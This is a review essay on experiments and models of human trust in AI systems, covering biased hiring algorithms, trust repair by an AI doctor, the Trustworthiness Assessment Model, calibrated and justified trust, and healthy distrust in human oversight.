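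Real hiring software often gives each applicant a score, which can hide a bias better than a mostly male list does. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) showed 260 German speakers eight male applicants for each of two jobs, with scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. Half of the participants saw scores that were 10 points lower for Turkish applicants than for equally qualified Germans. When the researchers asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, only 54 of these 130 people said yes, so almost 60% missed the bias. Fifteen of the 130 people who saw unbiased scores also said yes, which suggests some of the 54 were guessing.

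Participants who reported the bias rated the algorithm's fairness at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 among those who missed it. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were more likely to miss the bias. Participants who received biased scores corrected them somewhat more than the others did, but the size of their corrections did not predict whether they reported a bias. Some people may therefore rely less on a biased system without recognising what is wrong with it.

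This experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed bias more easily in a colleague. It does suggest that experiments that use a mostly male list, which almost everyone notices, overstate how much trust a biased program would lose in an ordinary office.

### Whether a machine regains less trust

The X-ray experiment by Rieger, Kugler and colleagues is the most direct comparison with the 2022 result on trust recovery. The advice was perfect at first, then flawed, then perfect again. Trust fell and recovered as usual, and the recovery did not differ between the expert, the AI and the novice. This contradicts the 2022 result, but the X-ray errors had nothing to do with fairness, and the advice improved without an apology. People may forgive an inaccurate human and an inaccurate machine equally, yet still believe a colleague more readily than a program when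 told that a bias is gone.

Studies of how generative AI can repair trust after an error usually don't include a human for comparison. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, recruited 512 people in China and measured their trust in an AI doctor on a seven-point scale. Trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after they read a conversation in which the doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil. It rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss, after they read a longer version in which the doctor explained the error and offered either information or sympathy. Unlike the apology in the hiring experiment, this message did not coincide with a run of better advice, so the result shows more clearly what words alone can achieve. But no group reread the conversation without a repair message.

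The wording of the apology made only a small difference. Trust was 3.99 when the doctor blamed its own faulty information and 3.77 when it blamed the user for providing too little. This difference appeared only when participants saw an ordinary chat window. When the doctor looked human-like, blaming the user worked just as well. A program that looks more like a person may need a different apology, so it is harder to predict from the 2022 experiment how people would respond to a hiring assistant that talks.

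Neither of these recent experiments had people work with a present-day language model. The AI agent in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's game was only a label in a description. Chen and colleagues' participants read a fixed, AI-generated conversation and could not ask the doctor anything. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did talk to a working chatbot, but had no human adviser to compare it with. The comparisons between humans and machines therefore mostly measure what people expect when they read the words "automated system" or "AI". Those expectations may have changed since 2022, and a manager who uses a language model every day can also judge it from experience.

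## What it takes for trust in an AI system to be warranted

The hiring experiments measured how much people trusted a colleague or a system, but not whether that trust was warranted. A manager who stops trusting a program after one mostly male shortlist may be protecting applicants or giving up a good tool. To tell which, we need an account of how much trust the program deserves. Schlicker and Langer (2021) sketched one in *Towards Warranted Trust*. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), with Langer as last author, developed it into the Trustworthiness Assessment Model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* The older model by Mayer and colleagues starts from what the trustor perceives, and the new one adds the earlier step of how the trustee's actual characteristics lead to those perceptions.

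### Trustworthy by whose standards

Some facts about a system are the same for everyone, such as its error rate on a given set of data or the company behind it. Actual trustworthiness is the degree to which these facts meet one trustor's standards for a particular task at a particular time, so it can differ from person to person. Schlicker and colleagues compare the standards to a list of requirements. Someone who knew everything about the system could tick or cross out each item, and the completed list would represent its actual trustworthiness. Perceived trustworthiness is the list as a real trustor fills it in from partial evidence, with some items wrong and others left blank.

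Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, each require a program to classify melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 90% accuracy. The program is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, so it merits only the first person's trust. If 80% of the test images showed light skin, the vendor could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy. Both people would then conclude that the program met their standard, and the person with dark skin would be wrong.

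People with the same aim can also have different standards. A novice who wants a program to do better than they would alone might accept 85% accuracy, while an expert might need 95%.

### Four ways to misjudge a system

Schlicker and Langer took the next part of the model from research on how people judge personality. People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. A cue helps only if it is relevant and available, and the observer detects it and uses it properly. Schlicker and Langer apply the same four conditions to AI systems, and each can fail separately.

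A human-like appearance often makes people trust a system more, but it isn't relevant to whether the system is trustworthy, because a developer can give any program a face. Information about the quality of the training data is relevant, but users often have no access to it. If the vendor publishes this information behind an inconspicuous link, it is available, but a hurried user may not detect it. Finally, people may use a cue badly. For example, laypeople tend to give a few experiences of their own more weight than the results of large-scale tests.

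The remedy depends on which condition fails. Training users won't help if the vendor keeps the relevant information secret. If users misread the information they already have, publishing more of it won't solve the problem.

Many cues come from other people. A developer tests a system and reports its accuracy, a certifier uses the report to award a label, and a manager reads the label and recommends the system to a colleague. Each of them judges the system by their own standards and passes on only the result. A colleague who recommends a hiring program because it saves time may mislead a manager who wants fair shortlists. Schlicker and colleagues similarly warn that buyers who see a "trustworthy AI" label may assume that the certifier shares their standards, and recommend that such labels come with a summary of the standards applied.

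Participants in the 2022 hiring experiment received a message that the bias problem had been solved. The message was also a second-hand cue, which they could not check until they saw first-hand evidence in the next shortlists.

Interviews by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues in *Trustworthy enough?* support the idea that standards vary. The 65 interviewees had used a "virtual doctor" based on a large language model. Their trust in it ranged from none to complete, and many trusted it only under certain conditions. They differed in their standards, in what they compared the virtual doctor with and in which cues they looked for. They also cared about who had developed and tested it.

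### From judgement to action

People who judge a system accurately can still differ in how much they trust it. In the model, perceived trustworthiness has three parts: evidence that the system meets the person's standards, evidence that it does not, and remaining uncertainty. Trust begins when the favourable evidence passes a threshold and the person becomes willing to accept the known faults and the uncertainty. This threshold is lower for people who trust readily. Trusting behaviour has a second threshold, which rises with the possible losses and falls with the possible gains.

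For example, a manager might believe that a hiring program meets six of ten requirements and fails one, and be unsure about the other three. That may be enough to use its shortlist to hire a summer intern but not a finance director, even though the manager's opinion of the program is the same in both cases. The count is only an illustration, since Schlicker and colleagues expect people to combine cues in more complicated ways, and a single cue can outweigh several others.

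### What "calibrated trust" could mean

Researchers often say that trust should be calibrated, but they use the term in three ways. Some mean that perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, use this definition in their survey of 96 studies. Schlicker and colleagues agree that the match matters and object mostly to the term, since they would call the match an accurate judgement of trustworthiness.

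Others mean that the amount of trust matches some property of the system, usually its accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues object that this leaves out the trustor's judgement, and that it is unclear how an amount of trust could match a percentage. In their account, people have different thresholds for trusting, so two managers who both know that a program is 85% accurate may trust it to different degrees without either being mistaken about the program.

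A third group of researchers calls trust warranted when people accept a system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. Schlicker and colleagues treat this behaviour as separate from the judgement that comes before it. Someone who rightly judges a program to be 95% accurate may still accept a wrong output, and someone else may reject one only because company rules require it.

### Accurate and justified judgements

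Talk of calibration can also obscure the difference between an accurate judgement and a justified one. A judgement is accurate if it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. It is justified if the trustor made good use of the available cues they detected, even if it turns out to be wrong.

A manager who receives a shortlist of five men and one woman can infer little from this cue without knowing how many women applied. If half of a large pool of equally qualified applicants were women, a program that ignored sex would still put at least five men on a list of six about 11% of the time. A manager who puts the first such list down to chance is therefore reasoning well. If the program does favour men, the judgement is justified but inaccurate. Giving the manager a record of the program's earlier lists would remedy this, since four such lists in a row would occur by chance only about once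 in 7,000 times.

The manager may still misuse this record. Participants in the 2022 experiment rated the system's integrity higher than the colleague's before they had seen much of its work. A manager who is sure that programs are objective may explain away one list after another. Bias hidden in applicants' scores is even harder to detect, and most participants in the study of Turkish and German applicants missed it.

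A manager who distrusts all software may be right about a biased program without any evidence against it, which makes the judgement accurate but unjustified. If warranted trust required only an accurate judgement, a lucky guess in a program's favour would also count. One way to exclude lucky guesses is to require a reliable method. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* takes this approach, known in philosophy as reliabilism, which treats a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. This standard is stricter than that of Schlicker and colleagues, under which good use of misleading cues is enough.

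### Explanations that made errors more persuasive

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, with Langer as last author, tested whether explanations help people recognise bad advice. In 2022, they asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience selecting applicants, to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score from 0 to 100%. Three scores were accurate, meaning they matched the ratings of six graduate students in work psychology. The other three were 40% too low.

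Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were also too low. For example, the chart showed one applicant's above-average grade and fluent English as lowering the score. The researchers expected participants to compare the chart with the CV and notice the error.

| Average across participants | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
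|---|---|---|
| Score was unexpected (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence (1–5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Distance between participant's rating and score (points) | 14.65 | 26.94 |

Participants found the inaccurate scores more surprising and trusted the algorithm less after seeing them. Surprise statistically accounted for the whole effect on trust. However, participants reported surprise and trust at the same time, so the study cannot show that the surprise came first.

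Hunsicker and colleagues treat a smaller distance from the algorithm's score as more trusting behaviour. This measure is doubtful, because a participant who ignored the algorithm and read the CVs sensibly would also end up close to the accurate scores and far from the inaccurate ones. They also conclude that participants trusted the accurate scores too little, but a distance of 15 points may only show that participants sometimes disagreed with six students.

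The result for explanations avoids this problem, because both groups saw the same scores. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, participants who saw charts stayed closer to those scores, by about a third of a standard deviation according to the published correlation. They also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 versus 2.58 out of 5), but the wrong scores did not surprise them more. The finding was exploratory and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though it agrees with several earlier studies.

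In the model's terms, the charts made a relevant cue available, but participants either missed the contradiction with the CV or gave it too little weight. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of trustworthiness. If so, this effect did not come from perceived competence, which was no higher with charts. They did not measure whether the algorithm seemed more transparent.

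The finding matters for the human oversight that the AI Act calls for, because overseers need to know when to reject an output. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want developers to make relevant cues available, but this experiment suggests that providing cues alone can make overseers more confident without making them more critical. The errors in the experiment were also large and always in the same direction, so smaller ones would probably be harder to catch. Bias is even harder to catch, because an overseer who checks one applicant at a time may find each score plausible and never see that women score lower overall.

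### Telling people about a system's limits

Developers could also tell users in advance where a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with a representative sample of 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw a real AI model's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that most influenced the result.

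One group received only basic information beforehand. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A fifth saw both, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

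Ventura and colleagues expected the fifth group's trust to match the system's performance best, but the results only partly supported this. The fifth group differed significantly from the group with basic information on three of six performance benchmarks. Its average trust was also higher (73 compared with 67), although its members had just seen how fragile the predictions were. Participants may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty, but the study did not test this.

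Trust also did not come to match performance better over the 15 cases, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that short experience with a system may not be enough for this. However, participants never learned whether a prediction was correct. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model would not predict much learning without that feedback, which is the most relevant cue.

The study also measures calibration in the way that Schlicker and colleagues criticise, by comparing a trust rating of 70 with an accuracy of 70%. The set of images that participants saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, but only 6% of the variation in trust. Ventura and colleagues take the larger figure as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality, but much of it may result from how the gap is calculated. Most of the benchmarks differed between the sets, so the gaps would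 have differed even if participants had rated every set the same.

Participants barely distinguished the model's concepts, which is the most awkward result for the model. Their ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at .93, trustworthiness and accuracy at .91, and trust and accuracy at .87. This does not refute the model, because trust should rise with perceived trustworthiness under the model, and nothing in the study should have changed one without the other. Raising the stakes would be a better test, because it should make people less willing to act on a prediction but not change how trustworthy they think it is.

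The correlations show that researchers cannot separate these concepts just by asking people to rate "trust" and "trustworthiness". More specific questions work better, as the separate ratings of ability and integrity in the 2022 experiment showed. Schlicker and colleagues likewise recommend asking separately whether a trustee is capable and whether the trustor would give it control.

Measuring actual trustworthiness is harder, because it depends on standards that people may be unable to state. Both experiments used a fixed benchmark of accuracy instead, so neither directly tested the model's central idea, the match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Evidence from real workplaces is also scarce, as Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 they surveyed.

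### Trustworthy for the manager, unfair to applicants

If trustworthiness depends on the trustor's standards, a program might merit a manager's trust while treating applicants unfairly. Schlicker and colleagues say that people can raise a system's actual trustworthiness by lowering their standards. Lowering them is sensible for someone who expects perfection, but by the same reasoning, a manager could make a biased program trustworthy by no longer caring about bias.

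An AI system can merit its user's trust yet work poorly for some patients, without any bad intent. A dermatologist might require 90% accuracy across all patients, 80% of whom have light skin. A melanoma program with 92% accuracy overall would merit the dermatologist's trust, even if it misclassified one in five cases among patients with dark skin.

Schlicker and colleagues reply that standards are not arbitrary, because law, culture and public debate shape them and people largely agree on what trustworthiness involves. Most managers may share these standards, but a manager could still be indifferent to fairness.

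A better reply, based on the model, is that a system has a separate actual trustworthiness for each person judging it, so a program can meet the manager's standards and fail the applicants'. The manager's trust is warranted only in the sense that the manager has judged the program correctly, just as a burglar may be right to trust a skilled getaway driver. Whether the firm should use the program has to be decided by law or ethics. This reply works, but it means that warranted trust is not enough to make a system acceptable. Schlicker and colleagues discuss designers, certifiers, buyers and users as judges of a system, but not rejected applicants.

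In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a customer whose health insurer uses a program to predict illness and raise premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the program, the customer has good reason to distrust it, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk. Paaßen and colleagues call this healthy distrust, a justified wariness of how an organisation uses an AI system. The same program might not warrant this distrust if a doctor used it to plan check-ups.

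They also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A manager who adopts a hiring program chooses to take a risk, while the applicants face a danger they did not choose. For Luhmann, only those who choose a risk can trust, so it makes little sense to ask applicants to trust the program.

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model can accommodate part of this. A customer's standards could require that the system's owner have no conflicting interest, and the insurer would fail that requirement. The model is less helpful to someone who thinks machines should not make such decisions at all, since no improvement to the system would meet that objection.

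Paaßen and colleagues suggest that human oversight may also need some distrust, because overseers who never expect a system to fail have no reason to intervene. An overseer who suspected the charts in the hiring experiment might have checked them against the CVs. But too much distrust would lead overseers to reject good advice, and Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that it could keep useful systems from being adopted. They add that healthy distrust must be based on some knowledge or experience, and that people need the power to act on it. Workplace rules may require employees to follow a system they distrust, and an applicant who distrusts a hiring program can often do little except apply elsewhere.
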